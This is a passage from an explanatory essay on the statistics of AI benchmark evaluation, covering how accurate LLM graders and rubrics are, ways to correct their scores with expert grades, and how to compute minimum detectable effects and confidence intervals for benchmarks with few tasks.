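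A kappa of zero doesn't prove that a grader is bad, though. With only two failures among 29 answers, there is hardly any evidence on whether the grader can recognise a failure. *Autorubric* gives a 95% interval of 0 to 1 for the value of 0.47. For a criterion that nearly every answer meets, an evaluator learns more by collecting additional failed answers and reporting sensitivity and specificity separately.

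Repeatability is the easiest of the three to measure, because it needs no expert. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 PowerPoint editing tasks, shows why it isn't enough. The paper graded the same attempts five times on the 61 tasks whose rubrics include judgments by a model. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the average variance between gradings was 0.0008 for one system's attempts and 0.0062 for another's, or standard deviations of roughly 3 and 8 points out of 100. For more than half the tasks, the score hardly changed.

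The same team also checked accuracy. For 30 tasks, people produced attempts that deliberately made no progress, some progress, significant progress or a perfect result, and then compared the rubric's score with the intended category:

| Intended result | Expected score | Scores in the right range |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 0 | 100% |
| Some progress | above 0, below 0.5 | 44% |
| Significant progress | 0.5 or more, below 1 | 62% |
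| Perfect | 1 | 89% |

The grading was accurate for complete failures and fairly accurate for successes, but it often put partial successes in the wrong half of the scale. It still ranked attempts well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between its scores and the intended categories. Some mismatches came from human mistakes, such as accidentally changing the wrong slide, and others from the model, which in one case misidentified a farmer emoji as a king and deducted points for using a king to represent a classless society. Gandhi and colleagues repaired the faulty rubrics they found, so grading with the final version is probably somewhat more accurate than these figures indicate. But the grading was weakest at partial credit, which matters most on tasks too hard for current systems to complete.

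### Checks against experts

Starace and colleagues tested PaperBench's automated grader on attempts that people had already graded. The grader, which uses o3-mini, reached an *F1 score* of 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of the grader's passes that are correct with the share of met criteria that it passes, and a perfect score is 1. The larger model o1 scored 0.84 but cost $830 per paper instead of $66. They call the o3-mini grader a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert.

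The attempts covered only five papers, one of them from outside the main benchmark. They were partial replications that the team had written from scratch or adapted from the original authors' code, rather than submissions by the AI systems that PaperBench tests. If the grader had a specificity of 0.83 on the systems' submissions, it would pass 17% of unmet criteria, and no system could average much below 17%. But o3-mini averaged 2.6% and GPT-4o 4.1%, so the grader must have wrongly passed far fewer criteria on these weak submissions, perhaps because missing code is easy to spot. The 0.83 can't be used to correct the published scores, because a grader's accuracy depends on what it grades.

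The UK AI Security Institute found a serious grading error in its long-form tasks that repetition had not removed. In its petunia task, a model graded each answer ten times, and the final score was the median. Pencharz and colleagues gave experts a small subset of the answers that the model had graded as feasible, and the experts downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the answer did not name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, as the rubric requires. Many answers proposed a generic vector, and the model tended to accept it.

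If a model is lenient on this point, most of its grades will be lenient even if it grades the answer ten times. But the problem was simple to fix once the team had found it. If the experts think the name is unnecessary, they can delete the requirement, and if they think it is essential, they can add that a generic vector doesn't count. Which is right depends on plant genetics and can't be determined from agreement statistics.

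The experts checked only answers with high grades, so the 70% describes only those answers. Selecting answers for their high grades also selects the ones the grader overrated most. The check shows that many "feasible" verdicts were too high, but not how many good answers the grader rejected, so it gives neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. Estimating either one requires experts to grade some of the rejected answers too.

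*Autorubric* contains an even clearer case of an error specific to one criterion. One exam question awards credit for partially explaining how potential energy relates to ionization energy. The model's verdicts on this criterion matched the human grades on only 5 of 32 answers (15.6%, with a kappa of −0.385), and it tended to give credit where people had not. A separate criterion, worth twice as much, awards credit for explaining the relationship fully. People may have awarded the partial credit only when the explanation wasn't full, while the model, reading the criterion literally, also gave it to students who had explained everything. I can't confirm this, but the criterion with the second-lowest accuracy of all 27, at 45.2%, is also a "partial" criterion with a "full" counterpart. The error would not have averaged out over more answers, but clearer wording in the rubric might have prevented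 it.

Checks of graders have the same weakness as the benchmarks, because they include many grades but cover few tasks. PaperBench's check covers five papers, *PPT-EVAL*'s covers 30 tasks, and the chemistry data cover only four exam questions. If a grader's accuracy on PaperBench varied between papers with a standard deviation of 6 points, five papers would give a standard error of 6/√5, or 2.7 points. With so few papers, the 95% interval would extend about 7 points either side of the average. Calculating the standard error from the number of criteria instead of the number of papers would leave out most of this uncertainty.

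### One overall judgment or many small ones

Detailed rubrics rest on the idea that small questions are easier to judge than large ones. In April 2026, the research organisation RAND published a comparison that seems to contradict it. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five ways to have a language model grade open-ended work:

- *Single rubric*: the model reads the complete scoring guide and gives one score in one request.
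- *List of items*: the model judges each item in a separate request, and the passes are added up.
- *Decomposition*: another model breaks the guide down into a tree of criteria, and an algorithm sets their weights.
- *Metaprompting*: a model rewrites the guide in more detail before the grading.
- *Prompt optimisation*: software searches for the instructions that work best on artificial examples.

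The study used four collections of expert-graded work: school essays, answers to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and attempts by AI systems to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' scores on average, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better. For each collection, the study used either the list of items or decomposition, not both.

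| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology questions | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4 | 8.6 |
| Decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | – | – |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or close to best everywhere, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline result, a 9 to 25 point reduction in error, comes from a comparison with weaker models, Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano, which also used a single rubric. It therefore measures the benefit of a better model, not of a single rubric. The table compares the methods, and the differences there range from almost nothing to 37 points.

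The poor results for decomposition may not apply to the rubrics of PaperBench or the consulting benchmark. They come from criteria that a model wrote, with weights tuned on 85 artificial examples, and experts who write criteria for one particular task might do much better. The experts in the essay data also gave each essay a single overall score, which favours a grader that does the same.

The list of items is a fairer test, at least on the biology questions, because experts wrote between 1 and 22 items for each question. Judging items separately reduced the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26.3% to 15.5% and helped GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini a little, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o slightly worse. With only 48 questions, every difference except Haiku's is well within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many requirements at once. All five models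 tested are now old, so newer ones may handle longer lists, but PaperBench's rubrics are nearly 20 times as long as the longest list here.

The better arguments for separate judgments are that they reduce the influence of the grader's overall impression, as in Sunkavalli's experiment with student essays, and that they make errors visible. A single overall score would have hidden the criterion on which the chemistry grader was right only 15.6% of the time. On the petunia task, the experts could trace their disagreement to the vector because the rubric mentions it. Neither argument shows that the total score will be more accurate.

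Experts can also skip the criteria and choose the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared this method with rubric scoring on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a transaction checklist or analysing a court order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each document, instructed to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including depth, precision and nuance. Practising lawyers then either scored all three versions with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs.

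Pairwise choices reproduced the intended order almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, while rubric scores reached 0.150, barely better than a random order. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from 0.49 to 1.02. Comparing was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per pair versus 4.7 minutes per rubric. Comparisons still worked better than rubrics when GPT-5.4 did the grading.

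This is strong evidence that rubric scores can fail to reflect differences that experts notice easily. But the low correlation may not mean that the lawyers applied the rubrics badly. The same model wrote all three versions with access to the same documents. If each version contained the facts listed in the rubric, similar scores would be correct, and the rubric wouldn't measure depth or nuance. The "true" order is also only the order specified in the instructions. When GPT-5.4 compared versions one level apart, it preferred the supposedly better one in 69 of 100 cases for one pair of levels and 67 of 100 for the other, so the differences were not always obvious.

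Comparisons only produce an order, so they can't show whether the best of three contracts is good enough to sign, or which clause is missing from the worst. *JudgmentBench* recommends comparison as the default for legal work, and rubrics where the evaluator needs a diagnosis. I think the evidence supports using comparisons to rank systems on this kind of work. To claim that a system completes a certain share of tasks, an evaluator still needs criteria or some other absolute standard.

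### Correcting scores with a few reference grades

An evaluator who can't afford to have experts grade everything can have them grade a small part and use those grades to correct a model's grades on the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model's many grades give a biased average, while the experts' grades are too few to give a precise one on their own.

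One method runs the misclassification formula backwards. Solving it for the true rate gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - (1-q_0)}{q_1+q_0-1}$$

With the error rates from the earlier example, an observed 59% becomes (0.59 − 0.20)/0.65 = 60%, the true value. The evaluator estimates sensitivity from answers that the experts passed and specificity from those they failed. The mix of good and bad work in these answers can differ from the benchmark's, but the grader's error rates must be the same on both.

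The division magnifies any error in the observed rate. An error of 3 points becomes 4.6 points in the corrected rate when the denominator is 0.65, and 15 points when a poor grader brings the denominator down to 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends publishing the denominator along with the corrected score. It also warns against using one set of expert grades to correct several systems without a justification. If the grader's error rates differ between systems, a correction based on one system's answers will distort the comparison with another.

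*Prediction-powered inference* takes a different approach. It estimates the grader's average error directly and subtracts it. Let the model grade *N* answers on its own, and let both the model and an expert grade *n* others:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{model's average on the } N \text{ answers} + \text{average of (expert − model) on the } n \text{ answers}$$

Suppose the grading model gives 200 answers an average score of 59%. It gives another 20 answers an average of 62%, while an expert gives the same 20 an average of 52%. The model's scores are about 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the 200 answers is 49%.

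The gain in precision depends on how closely the model follows the expert from one answer to the next. Say that scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the difference between expert and model with one of 8 points. If the answers are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{200} + \frac{8^2}{20}} = \sqrt{2 + 3.2} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}$$

The expert's 20 grades alone would give a standard error of 20/√20, or 4.5 points. Adding the model's grades makes the estimate as precise as one based on 77 expert-graded answers. The model grades too high by a constant amount, but this doesn't reduce the gain in precision because the correction removes the error. A model whose errors vary widely from answer to answer can make the estimate worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later version of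 the method that addresses this by adjusting how much weight the model's grades receive.

The method can be used whatever the cause of the grader's errors, but it assumes that the expert-graded answers are a random sample of the same kind of answers as the rest. PaperBench's check wouldn't qualify, because its attempts came from a different source. The check on the petunia task wouldn't either, because the experts saw only answers with high grades. Most versions require the evaluator to choose which answers the experts will grade without looking at those answers' results, though some newer ones allow choices that depend on earlier grades.

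The example also uses 200 independent answers, which benchmarks of long tasks rarely yield. If the answers came from 20 tasks with ten runs each, the standard error would have to be calculated across tasks and would be larger. Suppose experts graded attempts at five of a benchmark's 20 tasks, and the difference between expert and model grades again had a standard deviation of 8 points across tasks. The correction would then have a standard error of 8/√5, or 3.6 points. It would on average add more error than it removes if the model grader is only 2 points too generous, but it would be well worth making if the grader is 10 points too generous. Either way, it would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 20 tasks.

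### A statistical model of graders

A more ambitious approach estimates the quality of the systems and the habits of the graders at the same time. Dubois and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed one in July 2025. It assumes that a score from 1 to 10 reflects an underlying value φ on a continuous scale, which a series of estimated cut-off points divides into the ten scores. In a full version, φ is a sum of several effects:

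$$\varphi = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{grader}} + \beta_{\text{system}} + \beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{grader, system}} + \beta_{\text{grader, task}}$$

The grader effect is how generous a grader is overall, and the system effect is how good a system is overall. The combined terms capture exceptions, such as a grader that favours one system or is unusually strict on one task. A grader effect that is the same for every system doesn't change their order, but a grader–system effect can. The analysis is *Bayesian*, so it starts from a rough assumption about each effect, updates it with the data, and reports a range of plausible values.

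An example from Dubois and colleagues shows what their statistical model adds to an agreement statistic. Human and AI graders score the same answers, and Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for more than two graders, is below zero, meaning that they agree less than chance would predict. The statistical model finds large grader effects and almost no grader–task effects, because the humans give higher scores throughout. Alpha rises substantially after Dubois and colleagues remove this constant difference. An evaluator can correct such a shift, whereas removing the same amount of random disagreement would take many more grades.

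All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover patterns built into the data. Real data may not fit the assumption that the effects simply add up. The evaluator also has to decide which effects to include, and the model can't detect a bias toward long answers unless length is one of them. Because the model uses human scores as the standard, it can't detect a mistake that the experts share.

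It also needs several graders to score overlapping sets of answers, and enough tasks to separate the graders' habits from the peculiarities of particular tasks. The example with task effects has four tasks, with 25 answers per system on each. That is enough to show that a grader is strict on one of those four tasks, but it gives little evidence of how strict the same grader would be on a fifth.

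## Precision and power when there are few tasks

Results from only 20 tasks are uncertain even if every grade is perfectly accurate. An evaluator can calculate in advance the *minimum detectable effect*, which is the smallest true difference between two systems that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%.

### Calculating the minimum detectable effect

Miller derives a formula for two systems, A and B, that attempt the same *n* tasks. With τ for variation between tasks and ω for variation between runs, as before, it is

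$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\tau_D^2 + \omega_A^2/r_A + \omega_B^2/r_B}{n}}$$

τ_D² (ω² in Miller's notation) is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the two systems' true scores. A system's true score on a task is its average over endless runs. τ_D² would be zero if A were better than B by the same amount on every task. The other two terms are each system's variance between runs, divided by its number of runs per task.

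The square root is the standard error of the average difference, and an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. A true difference of that size would pass the threshold only half the time, because chance lowers the observed gap as often as it raises it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes the minimum detectable effect 2.8 standard errors.

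For illustration, Miller sets τ_D² to 1/9, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1, and ignores variation between runs. The difference between the systems then has a standard deviation of 33 points across tasks. The formula gives:

| Tasks | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 20 | 21 points |
| 70 | 11 points |
| 240 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points |

Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference in score takes 969 questions and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. ResearchRubrics needed 28 hours per question, so writing 1,000 questions at that rate would take 28,000 hours.

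The variance of 1/9 is only an example, and partial-credit scores often vary less. On PaperBench, GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of 16.6 points across the 20 papers. If another system's scores varied as much and correlated with GPT-5.5's at 0.5, the paper-by-paper differences between the two systems would also have a standard deviation of 16.6 points, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 10 points instead of 21.

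An evaluator who has no such data needs a pilot. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites advice to estimate the variance from at least 20 pilot runs, and recommends adding a margin because the estimate is uncertain. The margin should be generous, because with 20 independent observations from a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. A calculated minimum detectable effect of 10 points could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 15.

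Assumptions about the correlation can matter even more. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans experiments on why AI agents fail, some of them with only 36 to 48 test situations. An earlier version of the plan put the smallest detectable difference in these small experiments at 8 to 12 points, assuming that paired results would be correlated. The current version drops that assumption, and the figure rises to roughly 20 points or more.

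### What pairing saves

A hard task lowers both systems' scores, and subtracting one score from the other task by task removes this shared effect. Suppose system A scores 60%, 40%, 30% and 10% on four tasks, while system B scores 50%, 35%, 15% and 0%. A leads by 10 points on average. Combining the two systems' separate standard errors gives a standard error of 15 points for that lead. But A's leads on the four tasks are 10, 5, 15 and 10 points, and the standard error of their average is only 2 points.

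In general, if *c* is the correlation between the two systems' true scores,

$$\tau_D^2 = \tau_A^2 + \tau_B^2 - 2c\,\tau_A\tau_B$$

If both systems' scores vary equally, pairing multiplies this variance by 1 − *c*. Without variation between runs, the number of tasks needed falls by the same factor. Miller's example assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have a variance of 1/12. Two unpaired systems would have a combined variance of 1/6, and pairing reduces it by a third to 1/9. Miller attributes this reduction to a correlation of 0.5, but by his own formula that would halve the variance to 1/12. The figure of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The table adds the unpaired case and a stronger correlation:

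| Tasks | Unpaired | Paired, *c* = 1/3 | Paired, *c* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| 70 | 14 points | 11 points | 8 points |
| 240 | 7 points | 6 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |

Pairing needs no extra runs if both systems have already attempted the same tasks, but it does require publishing each system's score on every task, because readers can't calculate the task-by-task differences from two averages.

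Pairing reduces the standard error more when the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. On the consulting benchmark, experts accepted only o3's answer on 10 of the 70 tasks, only Claude's on 8, and both on just one. The standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is 6.1 percentage points with pairing and 5.9 without, so pairing didn't help. The minimum detectable effect is about 17 points, which is larger than either system's acceptance rate (15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for Claude).

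### What repeated runs save

More runs per task reduce the last two terms of the formula. In Miller's example, each task is pass or fail and a system's chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, so the variance between runs is 1/6 for each system. With 198 tasks, going from one run per task to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

Runs cannot lower it below the value that τ_D² alone would give:

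$$\delta_{\min} = 2.8\,\frac{\tau_D}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In this example the floor is 6.6 points, so an unlimited number of runs would improve on ten runs by less than a point. Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs. Under the same assumptions, two runs reduce the variance of a single system's average by a third compared with one run, four reduce it by half, and six by 56%. The reduction cannot exceed 67%, however many runs are added.

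Some published advice on the number of runs seems to imply much greater precision. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per system, and detecting 1 point takes about 36. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the underlying study ran six configurations ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. These run counts apply to those 500 tasks and imply that the overall score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs. A claim about programming tasks in general must also account for variation between tasks. If τ_D² were 1/9, a test with 500 tasks could not reliably detect a difference below about 4 points, even with 3,600 runs per system.

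Miller advises against trying to gain precision by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. For example, suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so each question is either always right or always wrong. The variance between runs falls from 1/6 to zero, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, so one run is exactly as imprecise as before, and further runs no longer help. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

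### The objection to normal approximations

These calculations assume that if the evaluator drew many samples of tasks, the samples' average scores would follow a bell curve. The *central limit theorem* justifies this assumption for large samples, whatever the distribution of individual scores. Bowyer and colleagues argue against relying on it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, where the usual confidence intervals tend to be too narrow.

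With pass-or-fail tasks, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed pass rate and *n* is the number of tasks. The standard error is therefore too small when a sample happens to give a pass rate close to 0% or 100%. If a system passes every task or none, the confidence interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals that extended below 0% or above 100% in results from a 20-question test in which models spell out words with 26 single-letter tools.

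They measured the problem by simulation:

1. Draw a true accuracy at random, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely.
2. Simulate a test with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions.
3. Calculate an interval from the simulated answers and check whether it contains the true accuracy.
4. Repeat for 100 accuracies and 200 tests of each size per accuracy, which makes 80,000 tests.

*Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals had only 92.5% coverage, and coverage was lower on shorter tests.

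Much of the shortfall at 100 questions comes from perfect scores and zeros, which produce zero-width intervals that always miss the true accuracy. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all 101 possible scores. Coverage among the 99 scores in between is about 94.4%. With three questions, half of all simulated tests end in a perfect score or a zero, so coverage can't exceed 50%.

The danger therefore depends on the pass rate as well as the number of tasks. For 20 pass-or-fail tasks, the binomial distribution gives the exact coverage of the usual interval and of the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend among others:

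| True pass rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% | 92% | 96% |
| 5% | 64% | 92% |

A system with a true pass rate of 5% fails every task in a 20-task benchmark more than a third of the time. Hard benchmarks with strict pass rules often have pass rates near 5%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two models on the same questions, and questions that come in related groups, for which evaluators would use clustered standard errors. With few questions, intervals from both the ordinary and the clustered formulas fell short of the right coverage, and those from the usual formula for paired differences also fell well short. Only Bayesian methods did well at every sample size.

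That result partly follows from the set-up. The main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the Bayesian methods assumed at the start, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. To check how much this mattered, Bowyer and colleagues also drew accuracies from other distributions, concentrated near 17%, 50% or 83%. For a single model, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small tests, though less so as the number of questions grew. Intervals that are too wide are less harmful than intervals that are too narrow.

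Accounting for the objection hardly changes the minimum detectable effects in the table. For 20 tasks, replacing the normal distribution with the *t* distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, raises the minimum detectable effect from 21 to about 22 points. A wrong guess about the variance would change it far more.

### Intervals for passes and failures

Suppose a system passes 4 of 20 tasks. The usual formula gives 20% ± 17.5 points, or 2.5% to 37.5%.

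The *Wilson interval* uses the standard error that each candidate value would imply, instead of the one implied by the observed pass rate. It contains every true pass rate θ that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate *p*:

$$|p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Solving this for θ, with *z* = 1.96, gives the limits

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm \dfrac{z}{2n}\sqrt{4np(1-p) + z^2}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

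For 4 passes in 20, the interval runs from 8.1% to 41.6%. It lies higher than the usual interval because 4 passes would be much rarer at a true rate of 3% than at 40%.

The *beta-binomial* method is Bayesian, so it starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes what the evaluator assumes about the pass rate before seeing any results. The uniform prior, under which every rate is equally likely, is the beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1. Each pass adds one to the first parameter and each failure adds one to the second, so 4 passes and 16 failures give a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 17. Its middle 95% runs from 8.2% to 41.9%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. If the prior is right, this range contains the true rate with 95% probability, whereas the Wilson method produces intervals that contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

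A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that one system is better than another. The evaluator draws a few thousand pairs of pass rates from the two systems' beta distributions and counts how often the first is higher. This simple version ignores pairing, so Bowyer and colleagues use a more complicated model when both systems attempted the same questions.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) later identified a simpler method for paired data that does at least as well in the worst case. Arawjo simulated many methods on tests with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Bonett–Price interval for paired pass-or-fail results. It adds one imaginary task that only the first system passes and one that only the second passes, then applies the usual paired formula. On the consulting benchmark, the counts of 10 and 8 become 11 and 9 out of 72, and the interval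 for the difference in acceptance rates runs from −9 to +15 points.

In the worst simulated case, the Bonett–Price interval covered the true value 91.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. When there was no real difference, Bonett–Price falsely detected one in 1.2% of tests and the Bayesian method in 2.3%, both below the permitted 5%. Bonett–Price is more cautious and so has less power, detecting 20% of the real differences compared with 24% for the Bayesian method. For most evaluators, choosing between these two methods matters less than avoiding the usual formula.

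Arawjo also gives an example in which a small model sorted 120 customer support messages under eight sets of instructions. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the messages at random, and in 43% of draws the instructions with the highest score were not the best overall. After correction for the 28 comparisons between pairs, 20 messages were enough to rule out the worst instructions in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% for 80 messages.

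### Intervals and tests for partial credit

The Wilson and beta-binomial methods apply only to counts of passes and failures. A rubric score such as 62.5% is neither a pass nor a failure, and counting each criterion separately would treat correlated grades as independent. Methods that suit partial credit start from one score per task, averaged over runs.

The simplest method is the *t interval*, which replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with the larger one that small samples require, such as 2.09 for 20 tasks or 1.99 for 70. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of genetic data analysis, averages three runs for each of its 394 tasks and calculates a t interval from the task averages. The method is exact if scores follow a bell curve and works well for many other roughly symmetric distributions.

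The t interval is unreliable when most scores lie near one end of the scale. Suppose a system averages 5% on 20 hard tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The t interval runs from 0.3% to 9.7%. But a few rare successes could raise the average a lot, and a sample of 20 may contain none of them. The *logit-t interval* addresses this by calculating the limits in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converting them back. Here it runs from 1.9% to 12.4%, extending further above the average than below it.

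Another option is to bootstrap over whole tasks. ClawsBench uses the simplest form, the *percentile bootstrap*. With few tasks, its interval is too narrow even for well-behaved scores, because the method treats the spread observed in a small sample as the true spread. The interval is about 9% narrower than the t interval with 20 tasks and about half as wide with four.

Arawjo's simulations of fractional scores included evenly spread, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and some with many zeros. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals:

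| Method | One system, 15 tasks | One system, worst case | Paired difference, 15 tasks | Paired difference, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t interval | 87.9% | 37.6% | 94.9% | 86.7% |
| Logit-t interval | 95.4% | 90.4% | 95.1% | 86.7% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 37.4% | 91.7% | 82.3% |

Each worst case is the lowest coverage at any size from 15 to 100 tasks. The ordinary t interval can have very poor coverage for one system's average, but it is nearly always adequate for the difference between two systems, because differences can go in either direction and are usually more symmetric than the scores. A plain t interval on the paired differences is therefore a reasonable default for comparing two systems on partial credit.

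Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. That seems too strict as a general rule, because his simulated data include deliberately extreme cases. When he drew small samples from real benchmark results, percentile bootstrap intervals for paired pass-or-fail data contained the true value 83% of the time with 15 items, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired bootstrap to test whether AI agents improve with more test-time compute. It calculates each task's gain and resamples those gains, with 50 to 124 tasks from each of seven source benchmarks. The method is probably adequate at those sizes, but it would not be for a subgroup of 15 tasks.

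*Permutation tests* don't assume a particular shape for the distribution of score differences. If two systems' scores on each task were interchangeable, the difference between them would be equally likely to favour either system. The test reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination and counts how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

Suppose system A leads system B by 12, 9, 6, 5 and 3 points on five tasks and trails by 2 points on a sixth, for a total lead of 33 points. A two-sided sign-flip test compares this total with the totals from all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Four of them give a lead of at least 33 points for either system, so the p-value is 4/64, or 0.0625, just above the 5% threshold. If A had won all six tasks, the p-value would be 2/64, or 0.031. With only five tasks, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625,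 so the test could not reach the 5% level even if one system won every task by a wide margin.

A permutation test also gives only a p-value, and getting an interval takes further calculation. The test assumes that the differences would be symmetric if the systems were equal, so its result can be misleading when one system usually wins by a little but occasionally loses by a lot. In Arawjo's simulations of fractional scores, the permutation test and the paired t test both reported a false difference about 5% of the time and found 54% of the real ones. On scores from 1 to 5, where many differences are tied, the permutation test was too conservative and found 43% of real differences, compared with 49% for the t test.

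Arawjo prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. This makes it less sensitive to a single extreme task, but it does not test the average difference, which is what most benchmarks report. His software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and he has not yet published a validation of the software's intervals for repeated runs.

### Hierarchical models and the choice of prior

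A *hierarchical* model describes several levels of variation at once. In one such model, each task has its own true score, these true scores come from a common distribution with an unknown average and spread, and the scores of single runs vary around their task's true score. Fitting the model estimates all these quantities together. Bowyer and colleagues use a hierarchical model for grouped questions, where each group has its own success rate and these rates vary around an overall rate.

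Estimating the tasks together also improves the estimate for each one. On PaperBench, the standard deviation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's true scores was about 8.0 points across papers, and its runs on the same paper varied by about 6.6. Suppose one run scores 40% on a paper, when the average over all papers is 20%. Some of that lead is probably luck. If scores follow bell curves, the best estimate keeps this share of it:

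$$\frac{8.0^2}{8.0^2 + 6.6^2} \approx 0.6$$

The estimated true score on the paper is therefore about 32%. With three runs, the model would preserve about 80% of the lead, giving an estimate of 36%. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) found that analysing several data sets jointly gives more accurate estimates of this kind than averaging each data set's results separately. Its model also gives the probability that two systems are practically equivalent, which a significance test doesn't provide.

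The UK AI Security Institute introduced its own framework of this kind, HiBayES, in May 2025, and its *Science of Evaluations* page describes it as a flexible way to account for the hierarchical structure of advanced evaluations. Google used hierarchical models in *LearnLM* (2024), a study of AI tutors, because each expert assessed the same system several times. Treating those assessments as independent would have overstated the certainty of the results.

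A hierarchical model helps only if it includes the variation that matters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had scientists judge peer reviews written by people and by AI systems. Comparing the best human reviewer with GPT-5.2 on factual correctness gave a p-value of 0.046 when the analysis averaged the results for each paper, and below 0.001 when it used a hierarchical model of individual review comments. The study attributes the change to the greater power of using every comment. However, the model assumes that the gap between two reviewers is the same on every paper, which amounts to setting τ_D² to zero, although it allows some papers to be harder than others for all reviewers. If the gap does vary between papers, the smaller p-value overstates the evidence.

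*Don't Pass@k* (2025) extends the beta-binomial method from two outcomes to several, so it can handle rubrics with a few possible grades, such as no credit, half credit and full credit. The method gives an interval for the weighted average. This interval narrows as an evaluator adds runs, so it describes performance on the questions in the test, not on similar ones. The paper also advises declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise, independent averages, this requires a gap about 40% larger than the usual significance test does, which further reduces the already low power of a small benchmark.

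The standard objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior can influence the result, and with few tasks that influence can be large. A uniform prior is equivalent to adding one pass and one failure, so 4 passes in 20 tasks give an estimate of 5/22, or 23%. A prior equivalent to 20 tasks with a 50% pass rate would give 14/40, or 35%. With 200 passes in 1,000 tasks, that stronger prior would move the estimate only from 20% to 20.6%.

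Bowyer and colleagues reply that their uniform priors let the data largely determine the result, and that even when the prior was wrong, their intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. They agree that strong priors are risky because the information needed to choose a good one is rarely available. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) recommends stating the model and its priors and, in most cases, justifying them. An evaluator with 20 tasks should also repeat the analysis with another reasonable prior, because the data alone don't support a conclusion that changes with the prior. This check should include the prior for the spread between tasks, which is hard to estimate from so few tasks.

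### Why significant differences are often too large

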